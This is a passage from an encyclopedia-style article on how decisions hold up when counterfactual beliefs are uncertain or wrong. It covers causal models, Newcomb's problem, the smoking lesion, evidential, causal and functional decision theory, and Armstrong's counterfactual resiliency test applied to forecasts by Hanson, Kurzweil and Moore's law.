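# Counterfactual resiliency: how decisions fare when "what would happen if" is uncertain or wrong

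## What a decision takes from "what would happen if"

Counterfactual resiliency is the ability of a decision to stay sound when the agent is uncertain or wrong about what would happen under each option. The problem arises even in simple choices. One example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is a commuter who could cycle to work or take the bus, and who imagines how traffic would affect the ride. Suppose the bus takes 40 minutes. Cycling takes 25 minutes when the canal path is dry and 45 when flooding forces a detour, which happens on one morning in five. Her expected cycling time is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 45 = 29 minutes, so she cycles.

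She cycles partly because she believes the bus would take 40 minutes, which is a claim about a trip she does not make. If she had caught the bus, her reason would have included a claim about a bike ride that never took place. Every comparison of options relies on such claims, because the agent can carry out only one option but the comparison needs a figure for each.

Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "counterfactual resiliency" in 2012 for use in forecasting. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, defines it as a plausibility test for predictive models, particularly those that offer no causal explanation of their predictions. Applying the term to decisions extends Armstrong's usage, and this wider sense is not established. Researchers study parts of the wider question separately, under headings such as causal misspecification, logical counterfactuals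 and robustness.

### What the "if" holds fixed

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, under a condition that may not hold. The condition need not be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), someone says that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. The speaker may well be offering this as evidence that Jones did swallow it. A claim about the future can become a counterfactual merely because time passes. Once the coin has landed tails, "If the coin lands heads, you will win the bet" becomes "if it had landed heads, you would have won". The commuter's belief about the bus changes in the same way once she is on the bicycle.

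Counterfactual claims are hard to assess because they leave so many conditions unstated. In Nelson Goodman's 1947 example, nobody strikes a match, but it seems true that the match would have lit if someone had. That depends on there being oxygen, a dry match head, little wind, and so on, with no obvious end to the list. We can't hold every other actual fact fixed, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking. But the natural way to explain "cotenable" is that these facts would still have held if someone had struck the match, which is another counterfactual.

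In conversation, context usually settles which facts to keep, and different contexts can lead to opposite conclusions. Imagine a thrill-seeking friend on the edge of a high roof with no net below. If the friend jumped, the fall would be fatal. But the friend isn't suicidal and would never jump without a net, so we can also say that if the friend had jumped, there would have been a net and the friend would have been unharmed. Philosophers call this second claim a backtracking counterfactual because it revises the past to make the jump likely. Someone deciding whether to jump should rely on the first claim, which keeps the past as it was, including the lack of a net.

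Holding too much fixed also leads to bad choices. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He wrongly holds the result fixed when studying affects it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concludes that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts. Decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence this requires, as Newcomb's problem, below, shows.

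### Observing, intervening and looking back

Causal models provide a procedure for choosing what to hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces them to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl named his theory of counterfactuals "structural" after the equation models that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s.

A structural causal model is a set of equations stating how causes and background factors produce the value of each variable. *A Theory of Structural Determination* defines it as a triple (U, V, E), where U is the background factors, V is the variables that the model explains and E is the equations. For the commuter, U contains F, which is 1 on a flooded morning and 0 on a dry one. V contains her means of travel M and her travel time T. The equation for T gives 40 if M is the bus and 25 + 20F if M is the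 bicycle. The equation for M describes her habits. Suppose that until now she has always looked out of the window first and cycled only when the path was dry. Every ride in her diary then took 25 minutes, so the travel time estimated from the diary, given that she cycles, is 25 minutes.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts its link to its usual causes. If one day she has to decide the night before, without looking, we can work out what cycling would do by replacing the equation for M with "bicycle", leaving F with its one chance in five, and recomputing T. The result is 29. Pearl writes this operation as do(M = bicycle). Although her cycling was evidence that the path was dry, making her cycle doesn't dry it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning* gives a similar example in which a person who sees house lights on infers that someone is home, but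 a person who switches them on does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, meaning one that comes from outside the system, whether or not a person causes it.

All this answers the forward question of what will happen if I do something. A backward question starts from what has already happened. If a small fire breaks out in a barn, the sprinkler comes on, and the barn survives, would it have burned down otherwise? Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, use "counterfactual inference" for judgments of this backward kind. In Pearl's framework, these judgments need an extra step at the start, which is to revise the background factors using what one has seen. One then sets the variable and recomputes, as for a forward question. If the commuter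 takes the bus and sees from the top deck that the path is under water, she learns that F is 1 and that the ride would have taken 45 minutes. Her earlier figure of 29 was still right given what she knew the night before.

*Decision theory*, a 2009 post on LessWrong, works through the claim that if last Wednesday had been sunny, there would have been more people on the beach. In its model, the season affects the sunshine, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect the size of the crowd. To evaluate the claim, one keeps the day at Wednesday, sets the weather to sunny, ignores the season because setting the weather cuts the link between them, and reads off the new probabilities for the crowd. This method uses only one known fact, the day. Using another, such as how many people came despite the clouds, would also require revising the background factors.

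To choose between options, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took each one. Asking what would have happened if it had chosen differently matters for its next choice. *Counterfactuals* cites experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne in which people who made plans based on certain thoughts about what might have been did better in similar situations afterwards, while people who dwelt on how much worse things could have gone did not improve.

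### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists score an act by its expected utility, an average of the values of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the general form, which for an act A and possible states of the world S is

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A & S).

Here P is probability and U is utility. How one reads the "if" in this formula matters little in most everyday problems but a great deal in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick published this problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, in 1969.

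An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would leave the $1,000 behind. Nothing she does now can change the contents. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), 99% of the predictor's past predictions were correct.

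| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. It reads "S if A" as the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), defined as P(S & A) / P(A). Taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so the opaque box is 99% likely to be full given one-boxing and 1% likely to be full given two-boxing. With a dollar counting as a unit of utility:

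- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the one-box figure at this point, evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same sum a few pages later.)

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes working out those consequences by imagining the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward. The contents of the box lie in the past, so they stay the same. If p is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.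 Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p and in each column of the table, so the agent takes both boxes.

Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that this rule should use the probability of the conditional "if A were performed, S would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. Brian Hedden has since suggested that "counterfactual decision theory" would be a better name, though J. Dimitri Gallow thinks the change unnecessary. Lewis preferred to put the causal information into the states. Each state is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do or don't depend on her available acts. The agent averages over these hypotheses with weights that her choice does not affect. In Newcomb's problem there are in effect two hypotheses, "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever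 I do", and the result is the same $1,000 advantage.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and somebody enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both display 7336, though neither causes the other's display. The agent asks what would be true if her procedure output "one box", and supposes that an accurate forecast of the procedure would have had the same result. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99 if she supposes that she takes one box, and 0.01 if she supposes that she takes both. The values are again $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box. Her procedure has only one possible output on a given input, so at least one of her suppositions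 is a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose condition is logically impossible.

Here EDT and FDT agree on every figure, but they arrive there by different operations. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, with V for value, the quantities each theory maximises are, slightly simplified:

- EDT: E(V | act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(output of my decision function = a))

A smaller example of theirs shows why conditioning and intervening differ even when no predictor is involved. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learned that a sensible person took the $1, we would guess that she had a good reason. Perhaps a man nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if we suppose that she takes the $1 and everything else stays as it is, she is just $99 worse off. CDT and FDT both evaluate choices in the second way, and disagree only about which other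 facts should vary with the choice.

Newcomb's problem is odd, but decisions without a predictor can share its structure. A decision is Newcomb-like if the state of the world already reflects a prediction of the choice or shares a cause with it. For example, if a medical condition causes both an illness and a harmless, pleasant habit, a person with the habit faces a Newcomb-like problem in deciding whether to continue it. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma also face one if they know that they think alike.

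### Three ways for a counterfactual to be wrong

A wrong number in the right model is the least troublesome fault. The commuter puts the chance of a flooded path at one in five. If the true chance is two in five, cycling takes 33 minutes on average and is still the right choice. If it is four in five, cycling takes 41 minutes on average and she should have caught the bus. Some choices do not depend on the uncertain number. For example, an agent who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes however wrong she is about p.

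A wrong model is harder to detect, because all its numbers may fit the record. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* considers an electrical resistor, which can be modelled with the voltage causing the current or the current causing the voltage. With suitable settings, the two models yield exactly the same actual behaviour and differ only about what the circuit would do if somebody changed something. Similarly, suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a fraud who always puts the million in the opaque box and has a trapdoor that removes it when the player reaches for the other box. The record of past winnings will look much the same as with an honest predictor. But the contents now depend causally on the act, so an agent who follows CDT and knows about the trapdoor will take one box. If she does not know about it, she will take both and lose nearly a million dollars because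 her causal model is wrong, not because of her decision theory. Philosophers have not settled what a model must get right to count as correct. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* opens with Gallow's complaint that relatively little work has been done on what a person commits to by endorsing a causal model.

An agent may also have the right model and the right numbers but use the wrong kind of counterfactual. *Decision theory* says that one could intervene at three places in a causal model of Newcomb's problem, namely the agent's action, the physical circuitry that produces it, or the output of the abstract computation that the circuitry carries out. If the agent intervenes on her action, the prediction stays the same and she takes both boxes. If she intervenes on the circuitry, the prediction changes provided the predictor has scanned that circuitry, and she takes one box. Intervening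 on the computation gives the same result here, but it also covers predictors and lookalikes that have never had physical contact with her. Agents who intervene at different places can agree about every physical fact, so examining the boxes more closely won't settle their disagreement. A misjudged flood risk is clearly an error, but whether any of these agents is at fault depends on which counterfactual a rational choice should use, and that is disputed.

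Whether the agent has allowed for the possibility of being wrong is a separate question. The commuter does not know whether the path is flooded, but she gives the dependency hypotheses "dry" and "flooded" weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the 29 minutes takes both into account. Suppose, however, that a bridge on the path is closed and the ride will take an hour and a quarter. She has no hypothesis for this, so she has given it no weight, and better information about the rain would only move weight from one false hypothesis to the other. Misspecification means that the truth is not among the hypotheses the agent considers. The agent's calculation can include each kind of uncertainty, as a spread of values for a number, as weights on several models, or as weights on several decision theories. It can also leave that uncertainty out, and the expected value will not reveal the omission, however precisely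 it is calculated.

The usual comparisons between decision theories leave out such errors. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that their agents have accurate models of the situations they face, because giving an agent a model of checkers when she is playing chess would reveal little about her skill at deciding. That is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the choice of counterfactual. They also expect agents with limited computing power to show similar relative strengths and weaknesses, but limited computing power is a different handicap from a false belief. An agent who one-boxes has an expected payoff of $990,000 only if the predictor really can predict her choice, and the calculation that favours her assumes it can.

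## Testing a forecast by changing history

In Newcomb's problem, the agent trusts the predictor because of its record. She assumes the record will continue, though she doesn't know how the predictor achieved it. Armstrong calls this kind of forecast a non-causal model because it extends past trends into the future without explaining them. Non-causal models can be quite accurate, and they are particularly useful when the causes are unknown or disputed. But they are hard to check because, unlike causal models, they include no claims about causes that a critic could question.

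Armstrong's 2012 post, *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, grew out of his reaction to three such forecasts about computing. He found Moore's law convincing, but doubted Robin Hanson's model of economic growth and Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. He could have objected that Hanson and Kurzweil lumped unrelated events together, but they could just as easily have objected that he ignored what the events had in common. The LessWrong post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* uses the term "reference class tennis" for this kind of dispute over which past cases a new case belongs with. Armstrong wanted a test that relied on more than private impressions.

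### The procedure

A model M turns trends T into a prediction P, and the real outcome is O. Armstrong tests M by imagining that history had gone differently, in two ways:

1. Change history so that T changes, and P with it, while O stays the same.
2. Change history so that O changes while T, and therefore P, stays the same.

If we can do either, he takes it as a strong indication that the model doesn't work. He reasons that if the model would have failed in a history that differs from ours only in ways it treats as irrelevant, its success in ours looks like luck. The altered history must fit our best knowledge of how the real world works, so critics can use what they know about climate, disease or economics against a model that mentions none of them. More familiar tests of resilience vary only the numbers inside the model.

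Armstrong illustrates the test with a model in which Western global domination was bound to come four centuries after Martin Luther published his 95 theses in 1517, whatever happened outside Europe. To change O alone, he imagines huge asteroids hitting the English Channel or a very deadly bird flu arriving from Asiatic Russia. Luther still publishes in 1517, so the model still predicts domination in 1917, but the West is too weak to dominate anyone. To change T and P alone, he imagines that the Church began abusing indulgences much earlier and a Luther-like figure protested in 1217. The authorities ignore or burn him, and the rest of Western history goes on as usual. The model now predicts domination in 1617, which is wrong.

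Armstrong also imagines the defender protesting that the forecast obviously assumed no asteroids. The defender adds that it assumed a literate population, printing presses and rulers willing to stand up to the Church, and that a society with all of these in 1217 would never have returned to the normal course of history. Armstrong is happy with this response because the defender has now stated assumptions he had left unspoken, so a test may improve a model even if it doesn't refute it.

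### Hanson, Kurzweil and Moore

Hanson, an economist, describes the past as a series of sudden accelerations in growth. He dates animal brains to about 600 million years ago, humans to 2 million, farming to 10,000 and industry to 200. He uses the intervals between such revolutions and the growth rates after them to predict another revolution about three centuries after the industrial one, with the economy then doubling every week or two. He argues that only workers who can be copied could make this happen, either artificial intelligence (AI) or whole brain emulations, which are simulations of scanned human brains.

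Armstrong finds Hanson's inputs easy to change. A different climate could have confined humans to hunting almost indefinitely. Highly nutritious crops and hundreds of domesticable species, instead of the actual 30 or 40, could have led to earlier farming. The ancient Greeks, who had steam engines and mathematicians, could have had an industrial revolution. In any of these histories, Hanson would have predicted a completely different date for brain emulations. Armstrong admits that these are huge changes, but says that Hanson's model treats growth rates alone as predictive. The model has a problem if its defender has to add that plate tectonics affects how soon after industrialisation emulations arrive.

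However, the first alteration requires O to stay the same while the inputs change, and an early industrial revolution might have brought emulations forward too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) partly addresses this problem by suggesting that a Greek industrial revolution would have been slower. The wait for the next revolution might then have been much longer than Hanson's three centuries.

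Armstrong's examples of changing O alone fit the procedure better. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice for scanning, and emulations might have arrived in the 1960s or 1970s while all of Hanson's dates stayed the same. But Armstrong concedes that life may not be able to develop this way, which fits poorly with his requirement that the histories be realistic. He also mentions early or late breakthroughs in neuroscience, which are more plausible.

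Kurzweil, an inventor and computer engineer, proposes a law in which one accelerating trend runs from the evolution of life through technology to computing. He uses it to predict an explosion of growth within about a century. Because Kurzweil's trend covers all of evolution, including its disasters, Armstrong tests it by adding more, such as a Toba eruption that kills all humans. Armstrong and colleagues add gamma-ray bursts that delay life by millions of years and a second, deadlier Black Death that ruins Europe before the Renaissance. They conclude that Kurzweil's law is almost certainly wrong, since accepting it means rejecting many accepted theories of evolution and social development, fields in which Kurzweil is not an expert.

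Armstrong and colleagues judge that the part of the law covering modern computing passes the test. They also checked predictions that Kurzweil had derived largely from that part. Nine volunteers assessed statements about 2009 from his 1999 book, and 42% of their assessments were true or weakly true. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. But the long-range law has no comparable score, so this result doesn't show that the test separates good forecasts from bad ones.

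Moore's law is the regular doubling of computer measures such as processing speed or the number of transistors on a chip. Armstrong tested it by imagining histories in which silicon was scarce, Intel went bankrupt early, or photolithography, the technique of printing circuits with light, was never discovered. None of these changes clearly stops the doubling, and the actual trend has continued through shifts between very different technologies, so he says it passes. According to the LessWrong wiki, his reason is that many factors contribute to the trend, which limits the effect of changing any one of them. He is more cautious in his own post, where he says that some trivial change might derail the trend, but nobody knows which one, so nobody can construct the altered history. This pass is therefore weaker evidence than the failures, since a trend can pass merely because we don't understand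 it.

A better explanation could even reverse the result of this test. Armstrong returned to the three forecasts in 2017 in *The Outside View isn't magic*, where a commenter suggested that Moore's law is a special case of Wright's law, under which costs fall as producers gain experience. Armstrong replied that this would strengthen his points. But it would also suggest that lower demand for computers could break Moore's law, because producers would make fewer chips, gain less experience and progress more slowly.

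Passing the test is also weak evidence that a trend will last. Armstrong alters only past events, but a commenter pointed out in 2012 that electronic components must have some minimum size, which would eventually limit the trend whatever had happened earlier. How long the trend lasts also depends on the measure used. Another commenter noted that clock speeds had apparently levelled off already, though transistor density was still doubling. Armstrong's 2017 description of Moore's law as "extremely strong" is not evidence about chips in 2026.

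### Objections and replies

A commenter on *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* asked how anyone can judge whether an altered history is plausible, since we can imagine many things that turn out to be impossible, and we mostly use non-causal models when we lack a good causal model to check against. If plausibility depends only on the critic's opinion, so does the whole argument. Armstrong replied that the critic has to give causal reasons why the altered history would change the result. He said the defender must then abandon the model, show that the altered history contradicts it, or refute the causal reasons.

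This gives the two sides something definite to argue about, but no standard for settling the argument. The example of a Greek industrial revolution shows how much a brief supposition can leave out. One commenter said that early steam engines required iron that was cheap enough and strong enough to hold pressure. Animals walking in a circle were also more economical than the engines until coal mining provided a fuel that animals couldn't eat. A Greek city with clever mathematicians would still have lacked the metal and the coal.

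Another commenter argued that a non-causal model does assume a cause but doesn't name it, so the hidden cause might rule out the altered history. Farming is a good test of this. According to one commenter, it began independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a couple of million years of hunting and gathering. Armstrong accepted that if farming arises at a set point for unknown reasons, Hanson's model becomes more likely and its inputs harder to change. Others proposed the end of the last glacial period as the common cause, though this was also disputed. If they are right, the coincidence doesn't help Hanson much, because a critic could imagine the ice age ending at a different time, which would change when farming began.

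Armstrong was also accused of testing Moore's law too gently. An asteroid that killed half of humanity in 1985 would have ended the doubling, as would a worldwide conversion to Amish principles. He replied that such events would ruin any forecast, and that he alters the kinds of event a model already covers but gives no causal role. Kurzweil's trend covers a period that includes meteor impacts and mass extinctions, so adding a few more should not disrupt it. Moore's law covers a period that includes recessions, which don't seem to have affected it. He thought a global communist takeover might affect it, in which case the law would need the words "in a market economy". Armstrong and colleagues later treated this as a hidden assumption that the test had uncovered, noting that Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

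Armstrong's rule is reasonable, but it favours narrow forecasts. A trend that covers fifty years of one industry is exposed to few kinds of event, so a critic has few ways to challenge it. Armstrong also still counts Moore's law as passing after he adds a condition about markets. Hanson's defender could add conditions about climate and crops, but would need many more of them, and they would undercut the claim that growth rates are enough.

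The simplest rival explanation of the results is that the theories rest on different amounts of data. One commenter counted a single case for the Luther theory, four for Hanson and about 25 for Moore's law, and suggested that any model with 25 successes would look robust. Armstrong replied that Hanson's and Kurzweil's models include Moore's law among their data, so they have at least as many cases. That reply is weak because, as another commenter explained, Hanson's claim concerns the length and growth rate of whole eras. Each case is an era or a transition between eras, and decades of chip data fall within a single era. In 2017 Armstrong said his first reason for distrusting both models was their small number of data points, which makes coincidence more likely.

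Armstrong's other reason in 2017 was that each revolution already has a decent local explanation, which makes a single explanation for all of them unlikely. He asked whether new documents about the industrial revolution would change anyone's view of the agricultural one. A commenter replied that enough new documents might, and suggested that changes in how innovations spread could link several of the transitions. Neither of Armstrong's 2017 reasons depends on imagining a different history, so someone could reject his 2012 test and still reach the same conclusions.

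According to Armstrong and colleagues, the test can refute the model, refute something we believed about the world, or reveal an assumption. They say they are looking for the points on which people disagree, not trying to rule models out. The wiki entry therefore overstates the result when it says that a model which fails the test "must be flawed". In 2012 Armstrong called the method "very informal and subjective" and hoped to formalise it. In the 2014 paper he and his colleagues applied it in much the same way and still expected to refine it.

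### What a decision inherits

Suppose the trustees of a foundation can either spend its money on vaccines now, which they estimate would do 10 units of good, or invest it until 2100. The invested fund will do 30 units of good if Hanson's next revolution has arrived by then and 5 if it hasn't. After studying his dates, the trustees put the chance that it will have arrived at 90%. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 27.5 units, so they wait.

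Armstrong's altered histories then persuade them that the dates of earlier revolutions are weak evidence about the next one. They no longer have grounds for the 90%, and the test gives them no other figure to use. If they use what neuroscientists know about scanning brains to settle on 10%, waiting is worth 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 units and they should buy the vaccines. The quality of their decision depended on the forecast because the revolution affected the value of only one option. If it would have added the same amount to both, they could have ignored Hanson's dates.

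A decision can go wrong even when its forecast passes this test. A chip company might cut its research budget because it expects Moore's law to hold anyway. One explanation Armstrong considers is that the law holds because chip companies use it to set their goals. If so, the trend has lasted partly because companies did not make such cuts. The company needs to know what would happen if it spent less, and it can't learn that from a model that extends the trend without accounting for what keeps it going.

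## Choosing what to hold fixed in Newcomb-like problems

A chip company that understood what keeps Moore's law going could work out what would happen if it spent less. In a Newcomb-like problem, an agent can understand her situation equally well, with every probability correct, and still choose badly, because she also has to decide which facts to hold fixed when she imagines acting otherwise. Which facts she holds fixed depends on whether she follows evidential, causal or functional decision theory (EDT, CDT or FDT).

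### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. Some people there have a lesion that makes them love smoking and tends to give them lung cancer, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. Should someone who enjoys smoking but doesn't know whether she has the lesion quit?

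Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. The risk of cancer is 80% with it and 5% without it. Of the carriers, 90% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. A town of 1,000 people then looks like this:

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 carriers | 180 | 144 | 20 | 16 |
| 800 others | 160 | 8 | 640 | 32 |
| Everyone | 340 | 152 (44.7%) | 660 | 48 (7.3%) |

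Now suppose the mayor forces everyone to smoke. The same 200 people have the lesion, and 160 of them get cancer. So do 40 of the others, which brings the cancer rate to 20% of the town. If she bans smoking instead, the rate is again 20%.

Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. With the town's figures, the two options are worth:

- under EDT, about $554,000 for smoking and $927,000 for refraining
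- under CDT, $801,000 for smoking and $800,000 for refraining

An agent who follows EDT therefore refrains, and would do so even if smoking were worth $370,000 to her. She gains nothing by refraining, because it affects neither her risk of cancer nor whether she is a carrier. Her figures are accurate, but the 44.7% and the 7.3% describe two groups with very different proportions of carriers. An agent who follows FDT smokes, like one who follows CDT. The FDT agent imagines her decision procedure giving a different output, and the lesion doesn't depend on that output because it contains no copy or model of the procedure.

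Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed. They argue that the agent who refrains has ignored some of her evidence. A lesion that makes people smoke presumably does so by making them want to, and she can notice whether she wants a cigarette before she decides. Suppose that all 200 carriers feel an urge to smoke and so do 100 of the others. Of the people with the urge, 90% smoke, and of the people without it, 10% do. These assumptions reproduce the table exactly. Among the 300 people with the urge, two thirds of the smokers (180 of 270) and two thirds of the non-smokers (20 of 30) are carriers, so an agent who feels the urge has a 55% chance of cancer whether she smokes or not. An agent who feels no urge has a 5% chance either way. Once an agent has taken into account whether she feels the urge, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so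 EDT recommends smoking too.

The defence works only if the lesion affects her choice entirely through something she can notice. If it also biased the way she weighed the arguments, her decision would still be a sign of the lesion. With these payoffs, she would refrain again if the remaining difference in cancer risk were more than one in a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the defence yields a version of EDT that favours smoking, but note that this version also favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They say EDT fails for similar reasons in other problems where the defence doesn't help.

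### One box or two

Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs as the smoking lesion. In both, a factor the agent can't affect by acting determines whether she gets $1,000,000, and she then decides whether to take a further $1,000. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that rational agents must treat the two problems alike, either smoking and taking both boxes or refraining and taking one box.

Supporters of taking both boxes rely on the similarity between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. They argue that just as giving up smoking wouldn't remove a lesion, leaving the $1,000 won't put $1,000,000 in the other box.

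Supporters of one-boxing point out that one-boxers win $990,000 on average and two-boxers $11,000. If two-boxing is rational, they argue, it is odd that the rational people end up poorer. The philosopher James Joyce gave the standard answer in 1999, when he argued that the predictor rewards irrationality and that an agent is not at fault for being in a situation that penalises good sense.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such situations are possible. A predictor could reward only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would take that as a reason to choose alphabetically. But they consider Newcomb's problem fair because its predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever her reasons, rather than only people who follow a particular rule. They add that the smoking lesion is a separate reason to think EDT irrational, but that it doesn't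 count against FDT, which recommends taking one box and smoking.

Their argument for treating the two problems differently uses a CDT agent who can bind herself in advance. She will sign a contract to take one box if it takes effect before the prediction, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. But she will refuse a contract never to smoke, because signing it wouldn't improve her chances of survival.

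A two-boxer can accept all of this. Signing the contract causes the predictor to fill the box, but leaving the $1,000 behind afterwards does not, and the agent in Newcomb's problem hasn't signed anything. The contracts show that the problems differ while the agent can still influence the predictor. Showing that they differ once she is standing in front of the boxes requires FDT's further claim that an accurate prediction depends on her procedure's later output. Someone unsure of that claim could give both CDT and FDT some weight.

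### A predictor who knows only your type

Debates about Newcomb's problem usually leave the predictor's method unexplained. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that this is why 57 years of discussion have produced no consensus. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, begins by asking how good the predictor needs to be. If she is right with probability R, EDT recommends one box whenever

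R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000,

which means whenever R is above 0.5005. A predictor who does slightly better than a coin toss is therefore enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, and Neal describes how someone with plenty of money and few scruples could achieve this today.

The predictor sorts people into categories, such as people under 180 cm tall who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Groups differ in most habits, so they very probably differ in how often they take one box. The predictor falsely tells a sample of people from each category that they are facing a real predictor with a proven record, and watches what they do. She then uses the results to predict what other people will do.

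In one of Neal's numerical examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in each group, she is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. She can make these rates equal by forecasting one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. She is then right about 77% of both. Average winnings follow from these figures:

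| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

One-boxers are much richer overall, but within each group two-boxers get $1,000 more. The people with urges in the smoking lesion problem fit the same pattern. Most one-boxers belong to the group whose boxes the predictor fills, and nobody can join that group by leaving the $1,000 behind. Neal concludes that taking both boxes is rational in cases like this, and he hopes the concrete details will make this obvious.

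An agent who knows her group and how the predictor treats it already knows the probability that the opaque box is full. Her choice doesn't change that probability, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. Neal doesn't count this as a Newcomb problem, because he requires that, given her choice, nothing the agent knows about herself should change how far she trusts the prediction. He therefore rejects a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty.

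The requirement is easier to meet if the categories depend on things people don't know about themselves, such as brain volume or gene variants. It can hold approximately even when they do know. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is right 70% of the time, and the agent knows that she belongs to a group containing a fifth of the population but not how often its members take one box. She should give the prediction about her roughly a 63% chance of being correct, which is still far above 50.05%. EDT therefore recommends one box, even though she would take both if she learned how the predictor treats her group, no matter what she learned.

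That is awkward for EDT, but it won't persuade a committed one-boxer to take both boxes. In every version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent would take both boxes if she learned the prediction. Neal contributes a mechanism so ordinary that the predictor looks much more like a lesion than a mind reader.

There is a little experimental support for such a mechanism. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. The program didn't exist, and the stakes were around a dollar. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule using the earlier answers that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that this probably overstates the rule's accuracy because they chose the rule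 using the same 40 people they tested it on.

He treats almost perfect prediction separately, arguing that a predictor could achieve it only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail, which is beyond present technology. Functionalists about consciousness hold that anything that works like a mind has experiences like a mind. On their view, the simulated participant would be conscious and couldn't tell that she was simulated. Anyone facing the choice then has to allow that she may be the simulation, in which case her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she gives this a probability of one half and cares about what the real participant wins. Taking one box adds 0.5 × $1,000,000 to the expected winnings and costs 0.5 × $1,000, so CDT recommends it. Someone who thinks that a simulation has no experiences can deny that she may be the simulation, since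 she would know from having experiences that she was the real participant.

FDT seems to give the same advice as Neal's version of CDT in both scenarios. An agent who follows it would take one box if the predictor simulated her, because the simulation runs her decision procedure. A forecast based on her height and brain volume doesn't involve her procedure, so she would take both boxes, unless enough of the people in the predictor's sample reasoned exactly as she does. The advice differs if both boxes are transparent. Neal notes that supporters of EDT and CDT widely agree on then taking both, while Yudkowsky and Soares would take only one.

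### Death in Damascus

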